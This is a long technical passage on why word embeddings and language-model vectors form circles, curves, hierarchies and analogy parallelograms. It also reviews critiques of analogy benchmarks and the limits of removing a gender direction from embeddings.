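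Years do not wrap around, so their curve is open. The strongest pattern runs from early years to late ones, and the next contrasts the middle of the period with both ends. Together they make an arch. In vectors trained on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia, the years from 1700 to 2020 lie along such a curve, with kinks at the two world wars. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues attribute the kinks to the many articles about the wars, which make those years co-occur with others in unusual ways.

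The waves also explain why a simple weighted sum of a vector's numbers can recover the date. A sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and each faster wave makes the approximation closer. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues fitted such sums to 60 randomly chosen years from 1900 to 2020 and tested them on the others. The error on the fitted years fell at about the predicted rate as they used more patterns.

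Geography works in much the same way in two dimensions. When co-occurrence depends on the distance between two places, the strongest patterns vary slowly across the map. The vectors for the 48 contiguous US states have these patterns. This test is looser, because the researchers chose the predicted pattern's two parameters by eye and judged the agreement the same way.

The offset method fails on a circle, even though a circle is as regular as a parallelogram. If the months lie at equal intervals round a circle, the step from January to February points in the opposite direction to the step from July to August. For the analogy "January is to February as July is to ?", February − January + July therefore lands nearest to June rather than August. Each month is reached from the previous one by a rotation of a twelfth of a turn, which no single offset can represent. Vectors do encode relations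 systematically, as the arithmetic account holds, but constant differences are only one form this can take. The proximity account correctly predicts that June and August are the neighbours of July, but a list of neighbours does not show that the whole set forms a ring.

A model can give every word both a season and a set of yes-or-no attributes. PMI is then the sum of a seasonal part and a part from the yes-or-no attributes, and the circle and the parallelograms occupy separate dimensions.

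The derivations assume that the vectors are long enough to reproduce the whole table and that the table has no negative eigenvalues. The Wikipedia table has some negative eigenvalues. The theory still correctly predicts the shapes and relative sizes of the waves, but usually not their absolute sizes.

### Hierarchies of categories

Andres Nava and Matthieu Wyart applied the same reasoning to categories in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026). They used WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy from general to specific, such as organism, animal, bird and owl. The distance between two words is the number of steps between them in this tree. On Wikipedia, the average value in the target matrix falls by about 70% with each step:

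average value ≈ 1.97 × e^(−1.24 × distance)

In an example tree, "organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". If the values depend only on distance, the strongest pattern gives every word a weight of the same sign. The next separates plants from animals and has an eigenvalue of about 2.7. The patterns that separate flowers from trees and birds from fish have eigenvalues of about 1.8. Broad divisions are stronger because they involve more words. Short vectors therefore separate animals from plants before they separate birds from fish, which produces clusters within clusters. Under this theory, the upper levels of the hierarchy would produce groups like those on Burgess's maps, such as animals and places.

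To test this, Nava and Wyart sampled trees of 15 words from WordNet, up to 5,000 below each of 21 starting words. They compared the strongest patterns in the words' vectors with the predicted ones. The match was clearly better than with shuffled vectors, even when they shuffled the vectors only within a tree. It also held below most of 144 starting words when they used smaller trees of seven words.

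The exact result requires a symmetrical tree, but WordNet's branches are uneven. Nava and Wyart sampled only symmetrical parts of it and left out ambiguous words. They had also chosen the formula to fit average values, and individual pairs of words vary around those averages. The experiment supports the order from broad to fine divisions, but gives little evidence of how well that order holds for an ordinary, messy set of nouns.

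### Deleting the pairs

*Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings* (Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos, 2020) tested whether offsets like the one from "king" to "queen" depend on how often the two words occur together. For the pairs that illustrate a relation, Chiang and colleagues removed every sentence containing both words from the training text. The vectors could still complete the analogies, so they concluded that the co-occurrence of the related words is "not the main source" of the regularity.

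Korchinski and colleagues got the same result by deleting the cells for such pairs from their Wikipedia table, and accuracy fell very little. Their model explains why. With eight attributes there are 256 words, and deleting every pair that differs only in gender changes one cell in each row of 256. The gender pattern remains in the other 255. "King" still matches every other male word in gender and differs from every female word except its counterpart, and these cells fix its position. The deletion also adds weak patterns, which lower accuracy when the vectors are very long.

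In a harsher test on the months, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues edited the co-occurrence table. They set each of the 144 cells for pairs of months to the value that chance predicts, and left the months' counts with other words unchanged. They describe this as removing all the sentences in which two months co-occur, though they edited only the table. They then compressed the table, which covered 25,000 words, to vectors of 1,000 numbers. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between their vectors even came close to the original values.

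Compression restores the deleted values. Vectors long enough to reproduce the edited table exactly would also reproduce the blank cells, and the circle would disappear. Shorter vectors can keep only patterns that many words share, such as the seasonal pattern in words like "ski", "beach" and "hurricane". In the same way, latent semantic analysis made "gears" and "brakes" neighbours although they never occurred in the same article.

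A smaller experiment supports this explanation. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues built a table of only the 12 months and 10 seasonal words, again with the cells between months blanked out, and recovered the order of the months from it. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the order was lost. With more helper words, the error shrank roughly in proportion to one over the square root of their number, and seasonal words worked better than random ones. The seasonal words were expected to carry information about the months, because they were chosen for how closely their vectors were related to those of the months, but the experiment also shows that ten of them are enough to recover the order.

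Parallelograms and circles therefore depend much more on the wider vocabulary than on the words that form them. Lund and Burgess made a similar point about clusters when they observed that "road" and "street" are close although they seldom occur together. In both cases a word's position comes from its whole row. This is good evidence for the third position. If clusters came from shared contexts and offsets from direct co-occurrence, we would expect deletion to harm only the offsets.

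### From word embeddings to language models

A large language model contains a static embedding as well as context-dependent vectors. To predict the next token (a word or part of a word), it takes the dot product of the vector it has computed for the context with a fixed output vector for each token. Word2vec also uses a dot product, but its context is a single neighbouring word instead of the whole preceding text.

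Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, worked out what such training would do in an ideal case. Their analysis uses a table with a row for each word and a column for each context. Each cell starts as 1 if the word ever follows that context in the training text and 0 otherwise, and the column's average is then subtracted. The output vectors come from the strongest patterns in this table, and the model learns broad patterns before fine ones. Two words have similar rows if they can follow the same contexts, which is close to what Lund and Burgess meant by substitutes.

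In small experiments with 1,000 words and 10,000 contexts, single patterns usually had no clear meaning, but combining the signs of the five to seven strongest produced recognisable groups, such as past-tense verbs, numbers, months and proper names. Zhao and Thrampoulidis also found meaningful groups in the output vectors of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They could not build the full table for GPT-2's training text, so they did not show that these groups come from the table.

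The theory assumes that the vectors have at least as many numbers as there are words, and that training can give each context any vector. Real models are far from meeting the first assumption. Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, has about 256,000 tokens but vectors of only 2,048 numbers. The second assumption leaves out how a language model computes a context's vector.

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tracks the output vectors of Pythia, a family of research models with public checkpoints saved throughout training. WordNet categories such as animals became readable from the vectors early, between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. This fits the view that simple statistics shape the vocabulary first, although categories are evidence of clusters rather than of matching offsets.

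He and colleagues also show how much the output vectors leave out. After "The keys to the cabinet", an early version of Pythia ranked "is" above "are". When they combined the same context vector with the output vectors from the end of training, "are" ranked higher. The context vector already contained the information that the subject was plural, but the early output vectors did not yet turn it into the correct verb. A theory of the vocabulary's geometry does not explain how the model identified the subject.

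The hierarchies are also clearer in output vectors than inside the models. Nava and Wyart found the predicted order of broad and fine divisions in Gemma 2B's output vectors. In the middle layers of Gemma and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, the match was better than chance but much weaker. Nava and Wyart gave the models single words such as "Cat" without context and did not look for the best layer, which may partly explain the weaker match.

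In 2025, Kiho Park and colleagues found that the step from a general concept to a more specific one, such as from animal to bird, is nearly perpendicular to the general concept's vector. They explained this by its usefulness, because a model could then change which animal it is writing about without changing the fact that it is an animal. Nava and Wyart got almost the same angles from vectors calculated from their formula for co-occurrence alone. The angles are therefore not evidence that training produced this geometry because it is useful, though it may well be useful to the model.

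For months and years, similar shapes also appear in context-dependent vectors. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "The month of the year is" followed by a month, and recorded the vector at the last token. The months formed a circle and the years a curve, much like those from Wikipedia. One difference was that 1735, 1835 and 1935 had unusually similar vectors, because Gemma processes years digit by digit. Among the US states, the strongest pattern separated one-token names from two-token names such as "West Virginia", and the researchers left that pattern out of the comparison.

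In static vectors, "May" lies off the circle because the month shares its vector with the verb, and Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues had to leave it out when they calculated the circle's axes. In Gemma, it is also out of place when the prompt is only the word itself. With the context of the longer prompt, it moves towards its proper place from layer to layer. The static theory describes the circle but does not cover the process that corrects "May".

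Offsets in trained networks are seldom perfectly parallel. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, studied how they become parallel during training. They analysed a simple network that learns about two yes-or-no attributes, shape and colour, and calculated the cosine between the step from circle to square for red things and the same step for blue things. At any moment it is

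(1 − ν) / (1 + ν)

where ν is the strength of the pattern for the combination of shape and colour, divided by the strength of the pattern for shape. This is the same kind of combination pattern that spoils the analogies in Korchinski and colleagues' table of ratios, where ν is 0.72 and the formula gives the same cosine of 0.17. By the end of training, ν is the geometric mean of its values in the inputs and in the targets that the network learns to produce. If both are 0.25, the cosine settles at 0.6.

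Yang and colleagues also proved that two common nonlinear operations that networks apply between layers make such steps less parallel. They found the same effect in Gemma 4 and in DINOv3, an image model. Their exact solutions assume a network without such operations and highly symmetric data, and neither assumption holds for a language model. Still, their results give a reason to expect only approximate parallelograms inside a language model, even if the statistics of the text were ideal.

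Most of the language models in these studies are small, and all the deletion experiments used word embeddings. None of the researchers removed co-occurrences from a large language model's training text and retrained it. Because the shapes are similar, the same statistics are probably responsible in both word embeddings and language models, but only such an experiment could show whether a language model would still put the months in a circle without those statistics.

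## Do analogy scores measure relations or nearby words?

The offset method may return "queen" because the step from "man" to "woman" also leads from "king" to "queen" (the arithmetic account), or only because "queen" is already close to "king" (the proximity account). The two accounts predict different results when the offset is missing or wrong.

### Searching without the offset

Linzen tested these predictions on the Google analogies, using word2vec vectors trained on web pages and Wikipedia. For questions of the form "a is to a\* as b is to ?", Linzen compared the full offset method with three rules that use only part of the offset, none of it, or its opposite:

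| Rule | Point at which the search starts |
|---|---|
| Full method | b + (a\* − a) |
| Without a | b + a\* |
| b alone | b |
| Opposite direction | b − (a\* − a) |

None of these rules can return a, a\* or b. The third returns the nearest neighbour of b, regardless of the relation in the question.

For plurals, such as "banana is to bananas as dog is to ?", choosing the word nearest to the third word ("dog") gave the right answer 70% of the time. Using the full analogy method improved on this by only 10%, according to Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017) in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*. Even reversing the direction, which should lead away from plurals, gave the right answer 45% of the time. A high score on plurals therefore mostly shows that a noun's plural is close to its singular.

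Linzen also ran the full method with the question words allowed as answers. The closest word was b in 93% of cases and a\* in 5%, leaving about 2% for all other words, including the right answer. Linzen grants that a person would also rule out the question words, but a person would do so because they understand the question, whereas the arithmetic was supposed to produce the answer by itself.

Another test was to reverse the questions, so that "Chicago is to Illinois as Sacramento is to ?" becomes "Illinois is to Chicago as California is to ?". Both versions use the same two offsets with the signs changed, so reversal should make no difference if the score measures only how well the offsets match. But accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average, including drops from 69% to 17% for US cities and from 90% to 53% for the capitals of well-known countries. The drop for cities is partly because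 California has many cities and the test counts only one as correct. This doesn't explain the drop for capitals, since each question has only one right answer. Across the 14 relations, the change in the full method's accuracy correlated at 0.72 with the change when using only b, the third word in the question, so much of the difference comes from how easy the answer is to find among the neighbours of b.

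The results also contain good evidence for offsets. The full method beat the baselines on every relation, often by a wide margin. Baselines did poorly on superlatives, for example, so nearness cannot explain the full method's success there. The averages for three sizes of context window are:

| Words on each side | Full method | Without a | b alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 12% | 11% |
| 5 | 60% | 31% | 24% |
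| 10 | 58% | 32% | 25% |

The narrowest window has the lowest overall score but the largest gain from the offset, so choosing a space by overall score would mean rejecting the one with the most evidence of consistent offsets. Wide windows place associated words, such as a city and its state, close together. The ten-word window scored 68% on US cities, compared with 42% for the two-word window. On verb forms like "decrease" and "decreases", the two-word window scored 70% and the ten-word window 44%.

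Montalvão's *On the Information Content of Predictions in Word Analogy Tests* (2022) makes a similar comparison in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates. The first hint in an analogy question is that the answer is close to b, an idea Montalvão traces to Lund and Burgess. The second is that the answer lies in the direction of the offset. Picking one word from GloVe's vocabulary of 400,000 takes about 18.6 bits. On the Google analogies, the first hint supplied about 15.3 bits on average and the second added about 1.8. The offset added 5.1 bits for superlatives but only 0.5 for plurals. For the thesaurus relations in BATS, such as synonyms and opposites, it removed 1 bit, doubling the number of candidates.

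The gap between 15.3 and 1.8 bits exaggerates the importance of nearness because it depends on vocabulary size. Most of the 400,000 words are rare and far from b. With only the 10,000 most common words, the whole task would take 13.3 bits, and most of the reduction would be in the bits supplied by the first hint. A few bits can also make a large difference to accuracy. For nationalities, such as "Albania" and "Albanian", the offset's 1.2 bits raised Montalvão's estimate of accuracy from 29.5% to 68.8%.

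### Accuracy falls with distance

Rogers and colleagues asked how accuracy depends on the distances between the words in a question. They used the 40 relations in BATS, with GloVe vectors trained on news and Wikipedia and word2vec vectors trained on Google News. The table groups some of their GloVe results by the cosine between b and the right answer. For comparison, it includes LRCos, which uses a classifier instead of offsets.

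| Cosine of b with the right answer | Share of questions | Offset method | LRCos |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.1 | 8.5% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 13.1% | 7.1% | 20.8% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 15.9% | 17.3% | 47.9% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 10.1% | 56.2% | 76.4% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 3.1% | 85.5% | 88.5% |

In 36.5% of the GloVe questions, b was among the ten nearest neighbours of the right answer, and the offset method got 53.3% of these right. In another 41.6%, about 90 or more words were closer to the right answer than b was, and the method got 6.5% right. The pattern was the same for word2vec.

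Accuracy also rose when the two example words were close to each other. It rose when a\* was close to the right answer too, except that it dropped to 10% when the cosine between them was above 0.9. In those cases a\* and the right answer were often the same word, and the method cannot return a word that is already in the question. For example, the answer to "snow is to white as sugar is to ?" is "white".

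Rogers and colleagues conclude that an analogy score mostly reflects which kinds of related words a space happens to place close together. Every word is related to others in many ways, and no space can place it near all of them. For example, "happy" has to be near "glad" for a space to do well on synonyms, and near "happiness" for it to do well on word formation.

Offsets may still contribute to analogy scores despite the correlation with distance, because relations with close pairs may also have more regular offsets. "Dog" and "dogs" differ in little except number, while "bake" and "baker" differ in grammar, subject and the kinds of sentence they appear in. As Levy and Goldberg pointed out, two words should be close if a relation is the main difference between them. LRCos also did worse on distant pairs, but at moderate distances it was correct up to three times as often as the offset method,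 so distance is not the only reason the offset method fails.

A better test keeps the distance between the starting word and the correct answer fixed. Rogers and colleagues always started from "marry", with "remarry" as the correct answer, and changed only the example pair. Of the ten pairs they list, only "apply" and "reapply" led to "remarry". "Acquire" and "reacquire" led to "fiancée", "tell" and "retell" to "betrothed", and "invest" and "reinvest" to "marries". Some of these were near misses. With "tell" and "retell", the cosine with the predicted point was 0.51 for "betrothed" and 0.49 for "remarry". Since the distance from "marry" to "remarry" never changed, the different results must come from the example offsets, which evidently vary even for a relation as simple as adding "re-".

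### Why the search returns to its starting point

On BATS, letting the method return words from the question cut its accuracy from 26.1% to 6.0%. Rogers and colleagues took this as a sign that the offset is usually too small to move the search away from b. *Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020) found that the problem is the offset's direction, not its size. In the word2vec vectors they studied, offsets were about as long as the word vectors. The example offset was about as long as the one needed to get from b to the right answer, but it pointed in a different direction.

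A short calculation shows how closely the directions have to agree. Let b\* be the right answer, o the example offset a\* − a, and p the offset that the method needs, b\* − b. If all word vectors have length 1, the right answer beats b when (b + o) · b\* is greater than (b + o) · b. Subtracting one from the other leaves (b + o) · p, and b · p equals cos(b, b\*) − 1, so the condition is

o · p > 1 − cos(b, b\*)

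The squared length of p is 2 − 2 cos(b, b\*), which is twice the right-hand side. If o and p are equally long, the cosine between them must therefore be above 0.5, so the two offsets must be less than 60 degrees apart.

Real offsets are seldom that similar. Fournier and colleagues found an average cosine between offsets of about 0.30 for inflections, the highest of the four groups of relations in BATS. If b and b\* have a cosine of 0.6, each offset has a squared length of 0.8, and offsets with a cosine of 0.30 have a dot product of 0.24. This is less than the required 0.4, so b scores higher than b\*.

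Once b is excluded, the right answer only has to be closer than the remaining words, so weak agreement between offsets can be enough. In experiments by Rogers and colleagues, the right answer was among the three closest words 34.0% of the time when words from the question were allowed, and 38.8% when they were excluded. It often ranked just behind the question words, which the method normally skips.

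Fournier and colleagues also split the right answer's score into three parts:

(b + o) · b\* = b · b\* + o · p + o · b

The first part measures how close the right answer is to b. The second measures how well the offsets match. The third is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect which one is chosen. Averaged over the questions for each BATS relation, the first part was large and the second was almost always smaller, though it was positive for all 40 relations. Offsets can agree without any relation between the individual words, so the positive values alone do not show that the offsets are weak but real.

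### How two clusters make offsets look parallel

Suppose countries form one cluster and capital cities another. Any step from a country to a capital then goes from the first cluster to the second, so even mismatched steps, such as France to Beijing and China to Paris, point in roughly the same direction. The proximity account predicts clusters like these because countries can replace each other in text, and so can capitals.

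The size of the effect depends on the distance g between the centres of the two clusters and the typical (root-mean-square) distance s of a word from its own cluster's centre. Each word's vector is its cluster's centre plus a deviation. If we match countries and capitals at random, each offset is the step from the country centre to the capital centre, plus the capital's deviation, minus the country's.

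Now take two such offsets that involve four different words. The deviations are unrelated, so in the dot product they cancel on average and leave g². In the squared length of each offset, the deviations do not cancel. Each contributes s², for an average of g² + 2s². The expected cosine is therefore about

g² / (g² + 2s²)

The formula is approximate because it divides one average by another, but this matters little in vectors with many dimensions. With g = 2 and s = 1, the cosine is 4/6, or 0.67. Offsets can thus be within 50 degrees of each other even when no country has been matched with its capital.

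Correct matching is evidence for a relation only if it raises this figure. It will do so if the two clusters have a similar arrangement inside, with Paris on the same side of the capitals as France is of the countries. If the correlation between the deviations of matched words is r, the squared length of a correct offset shrinks to g² + 2s²(1 − r), and the expected cosine becomes

g² / (g² + 2s²(1 − r))

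With r = 0.5, the cosine in the example rises from 0.67 to 0.80. With r = 1, the cosine is 1 and the offsets match exactly. A perfect set of parallelograms is therefore two clusters, one a shifted copy of the other.

Drozd and colleagues improved accuracy by averaging the offsets of many pairs, which suggests that the offsets have a shared part. But the average offset from countries to capitals is the average capital vector minus the average country vector, so it stays the same even if countries are matched with the wrong capitals. A strong shared part therefore shows only that countries and capitals form two clusters. The evidence for a relation is how little the individual offsets deviate from the average.

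### Shuffling the pairs

Fournier and colleagues built a test around this comparison. They calculated the average cosine between the offsets of a relation's word pairs, which they call offset concentration. Then they kept the first word of every pair, shuffled the second words so that no pair was correct, and calculated the cosines again.

Their second measure, pairing consistency, is the probability that two correct offsets, picked at random, are more parallel than two shuffled ones. It is 0.5 if correct matching makes no difference and 1 if every cosine between correct offsets is higher than every cosine between shuffled ones. They averaged it over 50 shuffles. For the Google News word2vec vectors, the results were:

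| Relations in BATS | Average cosine, correct pairs | Average cosine, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflections | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Forming new words | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Facts about the world | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Thesaurus relations | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

For facts about the world, about 86% of the agreement between offsets remains after shuffling, so most of it comes from the clusters and little depends on which capital belongs to which country. For inflections, just over a third remains. Putting these averages into the two formulas above gives an r of about 0.7 for inflections and about 0.2 for facts. These are rough estimates, because each average covers ten different relations.

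Other controls confirm that agreement between offsets is poor evidence by itself. When Fournier and colleagues paired words from mismatched categories, such as singular nouns with past-tense verbs, the average cosine between offsets was sometimes higher than for the real relations. For facts about the world, replacing the first word of each pair with a random one gave an average of 0.204, compared with 0.198 for the correct pairs. The average fell to zero only when both words were random. Pairing consistency stayed at about 0.5 in all these controls, as it should.

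Fournier and colleagues conclude that the standard test is flawed but that word embeddings do encode linguistic regularities. The second conclusion is well supported for inflections and fairly well supported for word formation. Support is much weaker for facts and thesaurus relations, where correct offsets are more parallel than shuffled ones only slightly more than half the time. Even a pairing consistency score of 0.851 does not mean that the offsets form good parallelograms. The score measures how reliably correct offsets are more parallel than shuffled ones, and the correct offsets for inflections are still more than 70 degrees apart on average.

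The test also doesn't completely remove the effect of nearness. In the two-cluster model, correct matching makes offsets more parallel by making them shorter, so France has to be closer to Paris than to most other capitals. Fournier and colleagues found higher pairing consistency for relations whose words were closer together. But nearness alone is not enough to pass the test. If there is no step between the clusters, g is 0 and the expected cosine is 0 for both correct and shuffled pairs. This is roughly the case for synonyms, which are often close together but have no common direction between them.

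The choice of test affects which embedding looks best. Fournier and colleagues compared several, including Numberbatch, which also draws on a database of general knowledge, and the fixed token vectors of GPT-2:

| Vectors | Inflections, standard score | Inflections, pairing consistency | Facts, standard score | Facts, pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.6% | 0.851 | 19.8% | 0.559 |
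| GloVe | 64.5% | 0.860 | 28.1% | 0.623 |
| Numberbatch | 36.0% | 0.924 | 5.6% | 0.674 |
| GPT-2 tokens | 11.9% | 0.651 | 1.4% | 0.513 |

Numberbatch has the most consistent offsets of the four but scores far below word2vec and GloVe on the standard test. Word2vec and GloVe score higher on facts than on word formation in that test, but their pairing consistency is higher for word formation.

### Fewer rivals in longer vectors

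A standard analogy score depends on the other words in the vocabulary as well as the four in the question. Karkada and colleagues explained in 2025 that accuracy can stay high in long vectors, even though the offsets get noisier, because the rival words move away too.

To compare the two effects, they divided the cosine between the predicted point and the right answer by the highest cosine between the right answer and any word outside the analogy. This ratio stayed roughly constant in long vectors, so competition from other words weakened at about the same rate as the prediction got worse.

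Random vectors show why the number of dimensions has this effect. If 10,000 words pointed in random directions, the one closest to a given point would have a cosine with it of about 0.5 in 50 dimensions, 0.27 in 200 and 0.12 in 1,000. A right answer with a cosine of 0.4 would usually rank below the closest random vector in 50 dimensions and well above it in 1,000. Unrelated words spread out in a similar way, though related words such as "Kyoto" and "Tokyo" will be closer together than random vectors would be.

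One result from Rogers and colleagues seems to show the opposite, that right answers with more crowded surroundings are easier to find. They measured crowding by the cosine between the right answer and its fifth-nearest neighbour. In GloVe, accuracy was 11.3% when this cosine was between 0.4 and 0.5, and 44.2% when it was between 0.6 and 0.7. However, this compares different words within one space, and a word with many close neighbours is also likely to have b among them. Karkada and colleagues compared the same questions across spaces of different lengths, which is a better test of how rivals affect accuracy.

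Accuracy can therefore rise when vectors have more dimensions even if the offsets are no better. Part of the rise that Mikolov and colleagues reported in 2013 may come from having fewer rival words, but accuracy alone cannot show how much.

### What a fair test requires

Linzen recommended that researchers always report the score for b alone, and possibly the score without a, next to the full score. They should also report these scores separately for each relation. The Google analogies include 4,524 questions about the capitals of all countries and only 506 about male and female words, so the overall score hides most of the differences between relations.

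Beating b alone shows that the offset helps, but not that it encodes a relation. The offset from France to Beijing would also help find the capital of Japan, because it leads towards the capitals. A fair test must therefore also compare correct pairs with shuffled ones. Measuring only how well the correct offsets agree is not enough. *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines* (2023) points out that such a measure can give a perfect score to a useless space in which all the vectors have collapsed onto one point.

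Two embeddings should have the same vocabulary and vectors of the same length if their accuracy is to be compared. If the vocabularies differ in size, the correct answer competes with more words in one embedding than in the other. Restricting the permitted answers also changes the number of competing words. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025), which looks for parallelograms inside language models, allows only words that occur in the task as answers. This keeps the most relevant wrong answers, such as other capitals, but the scores are not comparable with those from a search of a whole vocabulary.

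Comparing offsets directly is less practical when there are few pairs. *[b] = [d]* (2026), which applies vector arithmetic to speech sounds, acknowledges that such tests are more robust but uses the standard test for its main results. On one of its two collections of recordings, the direct comparison would have left 36 of the 236 analogies, too few to study vowels and consonants separately.

Analogy tests of newer models still need baselines. Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, describe a 2023 experiment in which Stevenson and colleagues gave language models and children the same analogy questions. Several models did as well as 11-year-olds. On closer inspection, the models seemed to reach some answers by association with the third word in the question, without using the first two, which is the same shortcut as Linzen's rule of searching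 near b alone.

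## What remains when a gender direction is removed

Analogy scores don't make clear how much the step from "man" to "woman" encodes by itself. Another test is to remove that step from the vectors and examine what is left, as researchers trying to rid embeddings of gender stereotypes have done since 2015. On a strong version of the arithmetic account, gender exists in the vectors only as a consistent difference between words, so removing that difference would remove gender. The proximity account predicts that words with similar contexts will mostly stay close together afterward.

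### Subtracting the direction

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) titled their paper *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* after an analogy completed by the word2vec vectors they used, which were trained on Google News. To isolate gender, they took the offsets of ten word pairs, including "she" and "he", "her" and "his", and "Mary" and "John". The offsets were not parallel, partly because words like "man" have other uses ("man the station"). But a single direction accounted for most of the variation among the ten, which would not happen with random vectors. *The Geometry of Distributed Representations* (2020) also found roughly one important gender direction, and any others looked much like random directions.

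Call this direction g and give it length 1. The dot product w · g measures how far a word's vector w lies along it, and

w − (w · g) g

is the same vector with that part removed. Bolukbasi and colleagues applied this to every word that is not gendered by definition, then rescaled the results to length 1. They left words like "queen" with their gender, and adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that each neutral word was equally close to both.

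In an invented example, each word has two numbers. "She" is at (1, 0) and "he" is at (−1, 0), so the gender direction g is (1, 0). The second number represents other differences in use that correlate with gender in the text.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |
| receptionist | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) |
| captain | (−0.6, −0.8) | (0, −0.8) |
| boss | (−0.8, −0.6) | (0, −0.6) |

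"Nurse" is now equally close to "she" and "he". It is still much closer to "receptionist" than to "captain", because the second number separates the same two groups as the first.

The treatment worked by direct measures. The researchers used the vectors to generate 150 analogies for "she" and "he", and asked ten people whether each one was stereotyped. A majority said yes for 19% of the analogies before the treatment and 6% after it. The counterpart of "doctor" changed from "nurse" to "physician", and scores on standard tests of analogies and similarity hardly changed. In 2015 Schmidt had gone further and removed gender from all words, including the gendered ones. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a literature review, reports that "he" then became the 6th closest word to "she", up from 1,826th. This is good evidence that directions estimated from word pairs are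 real, because removing them greatly affected the words that should depend on them most.

### The clusters that remain

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested these treated vectors and a gender-neutral version of GloVe, which Jieyu Zhao and colleagues had trained to concentrate gender in the last number of each vector so that users could drop that number. Gonen and Goldberg excluded words that are gendered by definition. They measured the bias of every other word by its position along the direction from "she" to "he" in the original vectors, then selected the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words.

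They then sorted the treated vectors of these 1,000 words into two groups with k-means, which looks for compact clusters without using the gender labels. Random groups would match the labels about 50% of the time. These groups matched 92.5% of the time for Bolukbasi and colleagues' method and 85.6% for gender-neutral GloVe, compared with 99.9% and 100% for the untreated vectors. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words, but it was still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

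Removing g changed little because it subtracts (w · g)(v · g) from the dot product of two words w and v, and this product is usually small. For 327 occupations in the Google News vectors, the average absolute cosine with g was 0.08. For two occupations with that value, the dot product changes by only 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.0064, which is rarely enough to change a list of neighbours.

Gonen and Goldberg therefore proposed a measure called bias by neighbours, the percentage of a word's nearest neighbours, usually the nearest 100, that were male-biased in the original vectors. For a list of professions, this percentage correlated at 0.747 with the professions' original positions on the gender direction. After Bolukbasi and colleagues' treatment, the correlation was still 0.606. It was 0.820 for ordinary GloVe and 0.792 for gender-neutral GloVe. A classifier trained on 1,000 treated words also predicted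 the original bias of 4,000 others, with an accuracy of 88.9% for Bolukbasi and colleagues' method and 96.5% for gender-neutral GloVe.

Some of this clustering reflects subject matter rather than stereotypes. The male-biased words include "rookie" and "training camp", the female-biased ones include "bra" and "breastfeeding", and any good embedding will separate sport from motherhood. Bolukbasi and colleagues had made a similar point about "mathematician" and "geometry", which both lean male but are similar for other reasons. Reducing bias by neighbours to zero would therefore be a strange goal. The result is still a clear test of the proximity account, because the neighbourhoods depend on whole vectors and remained when the treatment changed only one direction.

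### A better direction, or more of them

One reply is that the researchers estimated the gender direction badly. In *Double-Hard Debias*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) suspected that word frequency distorts it. They retrained GloVe on a text in which every sentence containing "boy" appeared twice. The offset between "boy" and "girl" changed direction, and its length changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for "man" and "woman". To correct for this, they removed one of the strongest overall patterns in the vectors before removing the gender direction. They chose the pattern by trying each in turn and keeping the one whose removal gave the lowest k-means score.

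Du and Joseph (2020), in *MDR Cluster-Debias*, took the direction from the clusters. They collected the 1,000 nearest neighbours each of "he" and "she", found the direction in which these 2,000 words vary most, and removed it from the whole vocabulary.

A second reply is that removing one direction is not enough. In *Decision-Directed Data Decomposition*, Davis, Jackson and Lizotte (2020) trained a linear classifier to separate masculine words from feminine ones with a flat boundary. They removed the direction the classifier used, trained a new classifier on what was left, and repeated the process up to six times.

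All of these studies clustered 500 words from each side, with the following results:

| What the treatment removed | Vectors | Match before | Match after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction from ten word pairs | word2vec | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Two learned directions | word2vec | 99.8% | 95.9% |
| Four learned directions | word2vec | 99.8% | 87.4% |
| Six learned directions | word2vec | 99.8% | 74.3% |
| A strong overall pattern, then the pair direction | word2vec | 99.3% | 52.3% |
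| A strong overall pattern, then the pair direction | GloVe | 100% | 55.5% |
| Direction from the neighbours of "he" and "she" | GloVe | 99.9% | 53% |

The rows are only roughly comparable. For the pair direction alone on word2vec, Wang and colleagues measured 74.3%, while Gonen and Goldberg had measured 92.5%. The difference may be because Wang and colleagues skipped rescaling the vectors to length 1. Wang and colleagues' method also has an advantage on this test because they chose the extra pattern by its clustering score.

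Gender information can remain in the vectors even when the clustering score is low. In Du and Joseph's vectors, k-means was close to chance, but a nonlinear classifier, which can draw curved boundaries, still recovered the labels 80% of the time. The correlation for bias by neighbours fell only from 0.82 to 0.74. Du and Joseph reduced these figures to 52% and 0.38 by first transforming the whole space to flatten its curved structure. However, this also reduced the accuracy of a program that used the vectors to classify film reviews as positive or negative, from 80.9% to 68.5%.

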